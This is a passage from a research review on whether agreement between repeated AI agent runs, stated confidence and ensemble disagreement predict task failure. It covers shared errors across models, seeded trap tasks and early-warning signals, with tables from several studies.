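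Some of the agreement figures come from stricter tests than others. Mehta's ranges are across models, and the range for 200 questions uses the measure that worked best for each model. Bouchard and Chauhan's figure also uses the best measure, chosen after seeing the results. The last two rows each average a single measure over several models and benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' row, the measure of agreement is discrete semantic entropy, the version of semantic entropy that needs only the finished answers.

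There is no accepted number of steps at which a task becomes long-horizon. HotpotQA tasks are clearly not long-horizon, and the deep-research questions are the strongest candidates, averaging 32 steps on BrowseComp. ALFWorld runs are about as long, but many of their steps are as simple as walking to a countertop. Mehta also collected 1,000 runs on 50 coding tasks, which averaged 10 to 82 steps depending on the model. Success rates were available for only ten of those tasks, so the runs don't test whether agreement predicts success. None of the four studies used tasks nearly as long as the multi-day research tasks that OpenAI has described.

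### How much accuracy rises with agreement

Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions appeared in the ten runs of each question. The agent was much more likely to answer correctly on questions with at most two sequences than on those with four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, two sequences or fewer | Accuracy, four or more | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.775 |
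| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.619 |

An operator could accept an answer only when three runs agree on it. For GPT-5, this rule raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, but only 55% of the questions were answered. Claude and Llama also reached 87–88%, answering 62% and 54% of the questions. For Gemini, the rule raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though Gemini had the highest AUROC in the table. That AUROC came from the number of action sequences, whereas the rule uses agreement between answers, so some of Gemini's problems apparently showed up in its actions but not in its answers.

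The share of runs that agree is only a rough guide to the probability of a correct answer. In Mehta's data, this share differed from actual accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some of that gap would remain even for a perfect ensemble of ten runs.

Ma and colleagues measured the rank correlation between GraphACM's score and the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The correlation was 0.80–0.83 on ALFWorld, 0.57–0.74 on AppWorld and 0.25–0.40 on WebShop. They suggest that WebShop is harder because nearly every run searches, opens a product, selects options and buys, whether or not it chooses the right product.

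A threshold that works for one agent may be useless for another. On a set of coding tasks, Banerjee and Raichura found that an agent using GPT-4o solved 25% and had a consistency score of 0.81, while one using Llama 405B solved 26% and had a score of 0.07. These scores measure how similarly an agent behaves across different tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of how much repeated runs of one task would differ.

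### Which kind of agreement works best

Bouchard and Chauhan grouped their signals into families. For each family, they took the highest AUROC that any signal achieved on each pairing of a model and a dataset, and reported the average of these maximums.

| Family | Measures to choose from | Mean of the best scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between actions | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
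| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between outcomes, by a judge model | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Agreement between final messages | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 |

This method favours families with many measures, so the judge's 0.686 is a stronger result than it appears. P(True) alone averages 0.64 over the same pairings.

Scores varied widely around the averages. The judge reached its highest score with Qwen3.5-9B on the 50 airline tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.98. With the older Qwen2.5-7B on the same tasks, the overlap between the runs' action types scored 0.22, P(True) scored 0.23 and one of the token scores was 0.17. The agent succeeded on only ten of those tasks, and repeated failures help to explain why agreement scored so low. Counting the turns in the run would have given an AUROC of 0.70.

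Three further tests suggest that the judge's results don't depend on details of the set-up:

- A larger judge model changed the airline AUROCs by only 0.02 on average, and the highest rose from 0.87 to 0.89.
- When GPT-4o-mini called tools through its provider's own interface instead of writing actions as text, the retail AUROC was 0.761 instead of 0.759.
- Over all the τ²-bench pairings, the judge averaged 0.63 with one extra run and 0.68 with three. Several measures were still improving at three, so more runs would probably help.

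Comparing complete runs may also predict failure better than resampling single actions. When Bouchard and Chauhan resampled GPT-4o-mini's next actions only, on the airline tasks, the best AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the judge on complete runs. The test included only 12 successes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A measure that works on one benchmark can do no better than chance on another. Ma and colleagues retested Mehta's count of different action sequences and found an average AUROC of 0.63. The count reached 0.87 with one model on ALFWorld but only 0.48 to 0.53 on AppWorld. This is probably because almost every AppWorld run has a different sequence, so the count is nearly the same for every task. Bouchard and Chauhan's overlap of action types scored 0.72 to 0.88 on AppWorld but exactly 0.50 with all three models on WebShop, probably because every WebShop run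 uses the same few types of action.

GraphACM was more dependable. Of the eight signals Ma and colleagues tested, it ranked first or tied for first in six of the nine model-benchmark pairs and second in the other three. But unlike the simpler measures, it needs a state to be defined separately for each benchmark.

For tasks that end in a short answer, counting answers may be enough. In Li and colleagues' results, the six measures that use only the answers average 0.79 to 0.82 over the two models and three benchmarks, while the four that also use token probabilities average 0.67 to 0.73. Discrete semantic entropy averages 0.82, and the version that weights answers by the model's probabilities averages 0.67.

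### How much of this is difficulty or run length

These AUROCs provide little evidence about whether agreement can pick out a bad run. Mehta gave each task a single outcome, as did Ma and colleagues, and Bouchard and Chauhan graded only one run per task, so their AUROCs never compare two runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that even when a dataset included several graded runs per task, pairs of runs from the same task and model made up less than 0.07% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC.

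If agreement mainly identifies hard tasks, other methods may do that with less computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on coding tasks before the agent took its first step. A version that used only the text of the problem reached 0.79. Those tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above. None of the four studies compared agreement with such a predictor on its own tasks.

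Mehta controlled for difficulty, which he defined as a question's average accuracy over all four models. Among the 132 easiest questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank from 45 percentage points to 17 for Gemini, from 18 to 11 for Llama and from 33 to 7 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

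Difficulty therefore explains much of the relationship, though Mehta's adjustment may remove too much. The difficulty score includes the results of the model under test, so it partly contains the outcome that agreement is supposed to predict. Calculating difficulty from only the other three models' results would avoid this.

Run length is an even simpler signal. On τ²-bench, Bouchard and Chauhan's judge averaged an AUROC of 0.68, only about 0.02 higher than the AUROC for the number of turns, although the judge needed three extra runs per task. They didn't test whether combining the two signals would do better.

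Length probably also contributes to GraphACM's best results. On ALFWorld, where it scored 0.91 to 0.96, failed tasks took an average of 46 to 48 steps and successful ones 15 to 23, with a limit of 50. Ma and colleagues found that GraphACM's score ranked failed tasks above successful ones unless they divided it by the total number of actions. They didn't report how well length alone predicted failure, but given the large difference in steps, it may have done about as well as GraphACM.

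### Agreement against stated confidence

On 100 of the HotpotQA questions, Mehta compared agreement over five runs with the confidence rating the agent gave after each run. Agreement scored 0.74 for Llama, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Claude. Stated confidence scored 0.48, 0.55 and 0.52, about as good as guessing. Li and colleagues, again measuring agreement by discrete semantic entropy, found that stated confidence usually predicted better than agreement, as this table shows.

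| Benchmark | Average steps | Qwen3.5-122B, stated confidence | Qwen3.5-122B, agreement | GLM-4.7, stated confidence | GLM-4.7, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 21 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Agreement between complete runs predicted failure well in both studies, and better in Li and colleagues' than in Mehta's. The results conflict on stated confidence, which was a nearly useless predictor on HotpotQA but an excellent one on BrowseComp.

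The other two studies fall in between. GraphACM beat stated confidence in eight of nine pairings, but stated confidence averaged 0.77. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, self-assessment was strongest on the BFCL-v4 tasks. Agreement was ahead on the airline tasks, but clearly so only for Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.87 against 0.43.

Chance may explain part of Mehta's result. With only about 20 failures per model, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 to 0.14. Claude's gap of 0.13 is therefore weak evidence, but Llama's gap of 0.26 is harder to attribute to chance.

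**Task length.** Agreement predicted outcomes better than stated confidence on the shortest tasks in Li and colleagues' study and on Mehta's even shorter ones, which suggests that stated confidence becomes a better predictor as runs get longer. An agent that has spent 30 steps checking clues may have more evidence to judge its answer with. But GraphACM beat stated confidence on ALFWorld, where runs average 22 to 33 steps. Humanity's Last Exam questions also depend more on expert knowledge than BrowseComp's do, so length may not be the only reason the results differ. None of these studies varied the length while keeping the model and the type of task the same.

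Mehta tested none of the models that Li and colleagues tested, so differences between models could explain the whole conflict between their results. Such differences can be large. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of airline tasks, but P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen and 0.66 for MiniMax. Running Mehta's models on BrowseComp, or Li and colleagues' models on HotpotQA, would test this directly.

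**When and how the agent gives its confidence.** Mehta asked for a rating in a separate request after the run had ended. Li and colleagues had the agent report its confidence with every tool call, and used the last value. This is the only explanation that either study tested. For Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp benchmarks, Li and colleagues also tried a separate request after each step and a rating written between the agent's reasoning and its next action. With all three methods, confidence predicted the outcome poorly early in the run and much better at the end. Ma and colleagues had the agent assess whether each run had succeeded, which also worked reasonably well. A separate request is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although Mehta's models may have responded badly to his wording.

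Stated confidence has an advantage over agreement when the target is each run's success, because it can separate a successful run from a failed one on the same question, while agreement gives all eight runs the same score. It doesn't have this advantage when the target is whether the most common answer is correct. Li and colleagues describe their AUROC as a comparison across runs, which could explain why stated confidence did slightly better than agreement in their study. The choice of target doesn't explain why stated confidence was close to chance in Mehta's study, because Ma and colleagues also predicted one outcome per task and found an AUROC of 0.77 for stated confidence.

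*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects using two AUROCs. The first replaces each confidence rating with the average for its task, and the second compares only successful and failed attempts at the same task. Applying this method to Li and colleagues' eight runs per question would show how much of stated confidence's lead comes from distinguishing between runs of the same question.

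### Evidence from single questions

Work on models that answer questions without tools suggests that whether self-consistency or stated confidence does better can depend on the subject, even with the same model and method. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares self-consistency with stated confidence averaged over the same number of samples. With eight samples from gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence scored slightly higher on psychology questions (0.77 against 0.76) but lower on law questions (0.62 against 0.67).

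Which signal looks better can also depend on how the signals are scored. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. Self-consistency had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence, at 0.31 against 0.21. But when each signal was used to choose which questions to answer first, stated confidence gave a lower average error, at 0.30 against 0.44. With only 50 questions, neither difference is reliable.

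Mehta found that adding stated confidence to agreement didn't help, and for Llama it lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.70. He concluded that agreement already contains the useful information in stated confidence. A simpler explanation is that stated confidence had almost no useful information in his data, so including it mostly added noise.

Combining stated confidence with self-consistency clearly helped in the reasoning-model tests, where both signals worked. On psychology questions, averaged over three models, the combination gave an AUROC of 0.76 with two samples. With eight samples, stated confidence alone gave 0.74 and self-consistency alone gave 0.73. If the same holds for agents, an operator might do better with two runs and a confidence rating from each than with many runs and no ratings. None of the four agent studies tests this well on long tasks.

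### Disagreement among learned models of the world

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, tested a closely related idea before language-model agents existed. Some of these systems practise inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. If several such networks' predictions of the next state disagree, the system treats them as unreliable. This method resembles weather forecasting more closely than repeated agent runs do, because the networks predict measurable quantities and each has its own weights.

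*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested whether uncertainty signals track a learned model's true error. The researchers let a system practise inside the model, then loaded the same states and actions into the physics simulator that the model was supposed to imitate. They measured the true error as the difference between the predicted and simulated next states. Disagreement within an ensemble ranked these errors better than the other warning signals in the test. But for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the signals did relatively poorly on the states the system had visited while practising.

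Later results also suggest that disagreement predicts error best in familiar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) used five networks that differed only in their random seed. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those in training, but 0.03 when the actions were random.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a similar failure in networks that predict how a block will move. By step 10, unfamiliar actions had increased the error in the block's predicted position by a factor of 2.6, but disagreement by a factor of only 1.2. By step 50, the rank correlation between disagreement and error had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.2. Disagreement seemed to predict error much better when the researchers pooled all steps, but the step number alone predicted error just as well.

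Disagreement can be more informative than that. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the spread of the robot ensembles was far too small, but it still ranked their errors fairly well. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61 across all sequences and steps, and averaged 0.74 when comparing only different sequences at the same step. About half of the pooled relationship came from some sequences being harder than others, but disagreement still tracked error with both sequence and step held constant. None of the four studies of agreement between agent runs applied that control.

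The block experiment also included a shove that wasn't in the networks' input. The error in the predicted position grew to as much as 11 times its normal size, but disagreement didn't change, because every network had received the same input. A score that measures how unexpected the outcome was caught 85% of the strong shoves, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, while disagreement caught 6%.

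## Why runs can agree and still be wrong

Repeated runs of an agent can all go wrong together because they share weights, instructions and usually tools.

Suppose the result of a run is a number, such as the refund an agent calculates. Write the result of run $i$ as

$$x_i = y + c + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y$ is the correct value, $c$ is an error that every run on this task makes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the run's own random error, with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance among $M$ runs averages $\sigma^2$, while the squared error of their mean averages $c^2+\sigma^2/M$. If every run forgets a $20 fee and the random errors are about $1, the runs will agree to within a dollar or two and all be wrong by about $20. Extra runs reduce only $\sigma^2/M$, so they make the mean more precise around the wrong value. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the extreme case a self-consistent error, which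 it defines as the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in the model's default answer.

Agreement between runs can still predict failure if shared errors occur mostly on tasks where the runs also disagree. It becomes a worse predictor the more often runs share an error without disagreeing.

### Ensembles whose spread grows too slowly

Forecasters call an ensemble *underdispersive* if its spread is too small relative to its errors. One common cause is that every member uses the same imperfect model of the atmosphere. This cause is hard to isolate in real weather, so *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) used a simplified system whose true behaviour could be computed. Its eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and each is linked to 32 fast variables that represent processes too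 small for a forecasting model to resolve. The forecasting models contained only the slow variables and an approximation of the fast variables' effects.

The simplest approximation was a cubic formula for the average effect of the fast variables. Kühbacher and colleagues ran it from 20 slightly different versions of each of 300 starting states. The spread among the runs was still clearly too small for the size of their errors, because every run left out the same fluctuations around the average.

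In another ensemble, each member used different coefficients, drawn from the range that fitted the data. This ensemble was also clearly underdispersive. There was so much data that the range was tiny. All the members therefore had almost the same formula, close to the best cubic one, but no cubic formula could reproduce the missing fluctuations.

Adding random noise to the approximation helped most when the noise persisted from one time step to the next, because the differences between ensemble members could then build up. The error still grew faster than the spread between lead times 1 and 2 (roughly five and ten days of real weather), so the spread understated the error even more in every ensemble. If agent runs behave the same way, an agreement threshold that works on short tasks would be too lenient on long ones.

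An analyst can't fix an agent ensemble by raising the temperature. The persistent noise worked because it imitated real fluctuations that the formula lacked. More random token choices would make the shop agent's runs vary more, but they wouldn't represent what the agent has misunderstood about the complaint.

### Failed runs that match

Bouchard and Chauhan looked for shared errors directly. On τ²-bench, they sorted the comparisons between each reference run and its three extra runs by whether each run in the pair succeeded. The table pools all five models.

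| Outcomes of the two runs | Pairs | Equivalent, according to the judge model | Similarity of action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1,219 | 95% | 0.74 |
| One succeeds | 1,029 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Both fail | 1,918 | 40% | 0.52 |

Two failed runs match much less often than two successful ones, so agreement has some value as a signal. But these agents failed so often that double failures still account for many of the matches. They make up 46% of all pairs and, by the figures in the table, about 36% of the pairs the judge called equivalent. The 40% figure for double failures is also the least certain in its column, because the check of the judge against the database left them out.

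The judge's score also can't show whether another attempt is worthwhile. It averaged 0.96 on tasks that a model solved in all four runs, but 0.40 both on tasks it solved in only some runs and on tasks it never solved. Another attempt could help with the tasks it sometimes solved, but probably not with those it never solved.

Agreement predicted success worst for Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks. The model never solved 31 of the 50 tasks and always solved only one, so nearly all its successes came from tasks on which its results varied. Its action sequences were slightly more alike on the tasks it never solved (0.50) than on those it sometimes solved (0.46). Similarity of action sequences predicted success with an AUROC of 0.42, and similarity of action frequencies with an AUROC of 0.34. The judge's AUROC was higher, at 0.58, but its interval of 0.38 to 0.76 includes 0.5, so the result could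 be chance.

The problem can also affect the judge. With GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, where only 11% of runs succeeded, the judge's AUROC fell to 0.34. Bouchard and Chauhan attribute this to the large number of failed pairs it had to compare. They also caution that repeated mistakes don't explain every poor result, because failed runs usually differ.

Other tests have found the same kind of error. In Mehta's HotpotQA data, a model behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases, and its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. Mehta judged that about 70% of these were genuine commitments to a wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences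 for this to be coincidence.

Rewording a question doesn't necessarily expose an error that runs share. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each. In 77% of cases on difficult science questions, the now-dated GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it repeated a wrong answer this consistently for every person who tried them. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate.

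### Low variation at both extremes

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied variation on a larger scale, with 22 models each attempting 108 tasks three times. The tasks involve everyday and professional software and take about 20 turns on average. For each task, Lee defined the canonical path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Lee then measured a run's adherence to this path as the Jaccard similarity between that set and the tools used in the run.

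Adherence helps distinguish successful runs from failed ones on the same task. When a model both succeeded and failed on a task, its successful runs scored 0.060 higher on adherence on average (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). The variation in adherence among the three runs shows that their agreement is less informative.

| Results of the three runs | Combinations of model and task | Standard deviation of adherence | Share with a standard deviation below 0.05 |
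|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 286 | 0.086 | 33.0% |
| Mixed | 515 | 0.109 | 23.1% |
| All fail | 1,485 | 0.099 | 25.4% |

Variation is lowest when the agent always succeeds, higher when it always fails, and highest when its results are mixed. Any rule that treats low variation as safe will therefore accept some tasks on which the agent always fails. Here, a standard deviation below 0.05 raises the odds that the agent always succeeds, rather than always fails, by a factor of only 1.3 (33.0/25.4).

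How often such a rule is right depends mainly on the mix of tasks. Suppose the shares in the last column apply to every combination in the table. Excluding mixed results, only 20% of the low-variation cases would be consistent successes. If the numbers of consistent successes and failures were swapped, that figure would be 87%, even though the signal would be no better at telling successes from failures. It may therefore be dangerous to rely on a rule for hard tasks because it did well on an easy benchmark.

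These percentages are only illustrative because Lee couldn't measure adherence on tasks that too few other models had solved, and most of those tasks are consistent failures. Adherence also measures agreement only indirectly. Two runs can use different wrong tools and still be equally far from the canonical path, so runs in some of the low-variation failures may not be making the same mistake.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty

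Separately trained models can disagree where repeated runs of one model can't. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of a language model's error this disagreement reveals. They studied next-token prediction in ordinary text, not agent runs.

A model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Some of this loss, $E$, is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. Let $\bar{L}$ be the average loss of an ensemble's members and $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction. Then

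$$\bar{L}-E=\underbrace{(\bar{L}-L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}}-E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the predictions mainly by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The visible part then equals the members' average divergence from the combined prediction, so it is zero if they all agree. The invisible part is the error that remains in the combined prediction, including any error the members all share. For example, if the members' average loss is 2.0, the combined loss is 1.7 and the irreducible loss is 1.2, then the visible part is 0.3 of the 0.8 that a perfect model could avoid.

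Both parts shrink as models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. The visible part is proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. In one family of models that differ only in their random seeds, the exponent was 0.162 for the visible part and 0.240 for the invisible part. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would cut the visible part, disagreement, by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the remaining error in larger models, though the size of that share is uncertain because nobody knows $E$ exactly.

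Repeated runs of one agent don't get this benefit. Given the same text, the same weights make the same prediction (apart from rounding), so the visible part is zero. The runs differ only because tokens are sampled at random. Those differences can show that the model gives several options similar probabilities, but not that an equally good model would have made a different prediction.

Models that share part of their training fall between these extremes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models for a while, then made copies and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully separate training, the share of disagreement lost was about

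$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the copies shared. Copies that separated halfway lost about 63% of the disagreement, and the formula predicts a loss of 82% for copies that share 90% of their training. Training only a small set of added weights, a common and cheap way to adapt a model, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Five agents adapted from one base model may therefore provide much less variety than five separately trained ones, although nobody has shown that disagreement between agents' actions follows the same formula.

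### Using different models

Models from different companies don't share weights, but they may still have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated samples from one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated samples and 0.42 for the different models, which is lower but still far from independent. With three answers each, the mixed group's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher on average.

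*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the same problem as a number of votes. The errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula that converts repeated runs into independent ones, they were worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

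Even an accurate correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a whole panel fails, because there are some questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models on a set of math problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same 7.9%.

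Question format also affects how often all models fail on the same question. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every tested model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%. Most agent tasks are more like the questions without options.

Choosing a model from another family may help less than choosing a more accurate one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false statements. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false statements that both models in a pair accept. This share depends on the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors, and the formula is the same as the one for the chance that two steps both succeed.

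Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read models' internal activity and found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false statements, the lower correlation reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce that share to 4.2%. In their data, the share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but with another type of classifier it was slightly higher across families.

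Using more capable models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall. The result may not hold for today's models, but it suggests that a panel of the best models could be less varied than a panel of weaker ones.

Coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from earlier ones. On 16% of the chains, all ten models failed on the first attempt. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one.

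*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Four of the models it tested each completed 43 of 61 tasks, and all four failed on the same ten. Each also failed on eight others, and many of these differed between models. On tasks that at least one tested model had solved, the median overlap between two models' failures was only 20%. A second model would therefore expose many of the first model's failures, but it would also fail on the hardest tasks.

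Two agents can fail the same task without agreeing, however. If one edits the invoice module and the other breaks the login page, their disagreement is still a warning sign. Agreement misleads when they make the same mistake, as models often do when they choose from a list of answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The two coding benchmarks measure how often agents fail the same task, which is an upper limit on how often they agree on a wrong result. The true rate for long tasks may be much lower.

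### Different tools and outside checks

Changing the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, seems to help less than changing the model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested four models in three other harnesses. The models completed no more chains than before and failed largely at the same requests.

The kind of tool may matter more. Bouchard and Chauhan cite work by Xuan and colleagues, who found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for verification could improve their calibration. A better search tool might only help the shop agent find more code that seems to support its theory about the invoice module, but a trial order would show that the customer still pays the wrong amount.

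An outside check can also prompt an agent to fix a mistake it has missed. In the programming chains, one outside message raised the share of earlier failures that the agent repaired from 8–30% to 28–60%, depending on the conditions. Many failures remained, but the improvement didn't depend on runs disagreeing.

### Tasks with known traps

Agreement among ungraded runs can't show how often an agent makes the same error in every run. An analyst can estimate that rate with seeded tasks, which have a known answer and contain a deliberate trap. For the shop bug, the analyst could put a suspicious but harmless subtraction in the invoice module and the real fault in the checkout. The analyst would then run the agent five times on each of many such tasks and count the tasks on which it fell for the trap all five times.

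Estimating how often runs all make the same mistake requires a fair number of tasks with planted traps. If none of 50 such tasks produces a unanimous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of traps the analyst thought of. A high rate is therefore a good reason not to rely on agreement, but finding few unanimous mistakes is only weak evidence that relying on it is safe.

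Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They pair each statement with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose two models accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The check proves at least six shared errors but misses the other four, in which both models reject the true statement.

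An analyst could adapt this to agents by telling every run that there is only one fault, then asking some to confirm that it is in the invoice module and others to confirm that it is in the checkout. Runs that confirm whatever they are asked would contradict each other. But if every run has misread the complaint in the same way, they will all place the fault in the invoice module, whichever question they were asked, and the check will not detect the error.

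In the tests on statements, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' written answers, after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for a tendency to answer yes. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would make the check less useful, because it could remove the contradictions without removing the errors.

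## How early the signals become informative, and whether acting on them helps

The agreement scores so far come from finished runs, but a warning is more useful while someone can still stop or correct the run. In ALFWorld, that leaves little time. Lin and colleagues found that, in runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and about a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. At that step, both agents stated a confidence of about 0.85 in their action.

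### Stated confidence during deep-research runs

Li and colleagues cut their deep-research runs at eleven points and measured how well the signals available at each point predicted the final outcome. They tested stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities, and averaged each one's AUROC over the 15 combinations of five open-weight models and three benchmarks. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through the runs, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. Stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the end.

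The pattern was similar for all five models. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
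| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Kimi K2.6, the largest of the five models, had the highest success rate and the most informative early confidence. The other four show no steady trend with size.

Using the same signals in more elaborate ways barely helped. Taking the lowest confidence stated so far, instead of the latest, raised the average at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better at any point than stated confidence alone.

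The weakness could come partly from the wording of the question. In their main prompt, Li and colleagues asked the agents how likely the next tool call was to find useful information, and a search can be useful in a run that eventually fails. But when they used two alternative prompts to ask one model how likely its current path was to lead to the right answer, the pattern was the same.

The outcome can still be predictable half-way through a run. On BrowseComp, agreement among eight complete runs had an AUROC of 0.84 for both of the models tested, even though it gives every run of a question the same score. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore depended on the question, which was fixed before the first step. The 0.84 is slightly too high because the eight runs include the one whose outcome is being predicted. It also covers short runs, which the time course leaves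 out. Even so, the gap between 0.84 and 0.60 suggests that other runs of the same question provide a lot of information that is missing from an agent's confidence half-way through.

Li and colleagues didn't compute any agreement measures on partial runs because, they say, these measures multiply the computation and require completed answers. The second reason doesn't rule the measures out, since an analyst can restart an agent several times from a partial run and let each restart finish. Their title says that early uncertainty "cannot predict failure", but their evidence covers only signals read from a single run.

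### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. Confidence at step 3 may apply to a search that the agent drops at step 4. In the run where the agent was looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches. At step 5 it opened the right person's page, and its confidence rose to 85%. A monitor that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one just before the agent found the answer.

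The researchers counted these changes by searching the transcripts for 24 text patterns. In a check against 200 hand-labelled runs, almost every change this method detected was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real changes. In the five steps before a run's last detected change, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after that change, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

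Question difficulty might explain this, since harder questions could both cause more changes of direction and make early confidence less informative. Li and colleagues therefore grouped the BrowseComp questions by how many of GLM-4.7's eight runs on each question succeeded.

| Successes in eight runs | Runs with a change of direction | AUROC one step before the last change | AUROC five steps after it |
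|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 95% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3–5 | 86% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Confidence became more informative after the last change in all three groups, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Timing might, because steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence predicts better. A stricter test would compare runs that had made their last change by a given step with runs that hadn't. A live monitor couldn't use the finding directly, because nobody knows which change is the last until the run is over.

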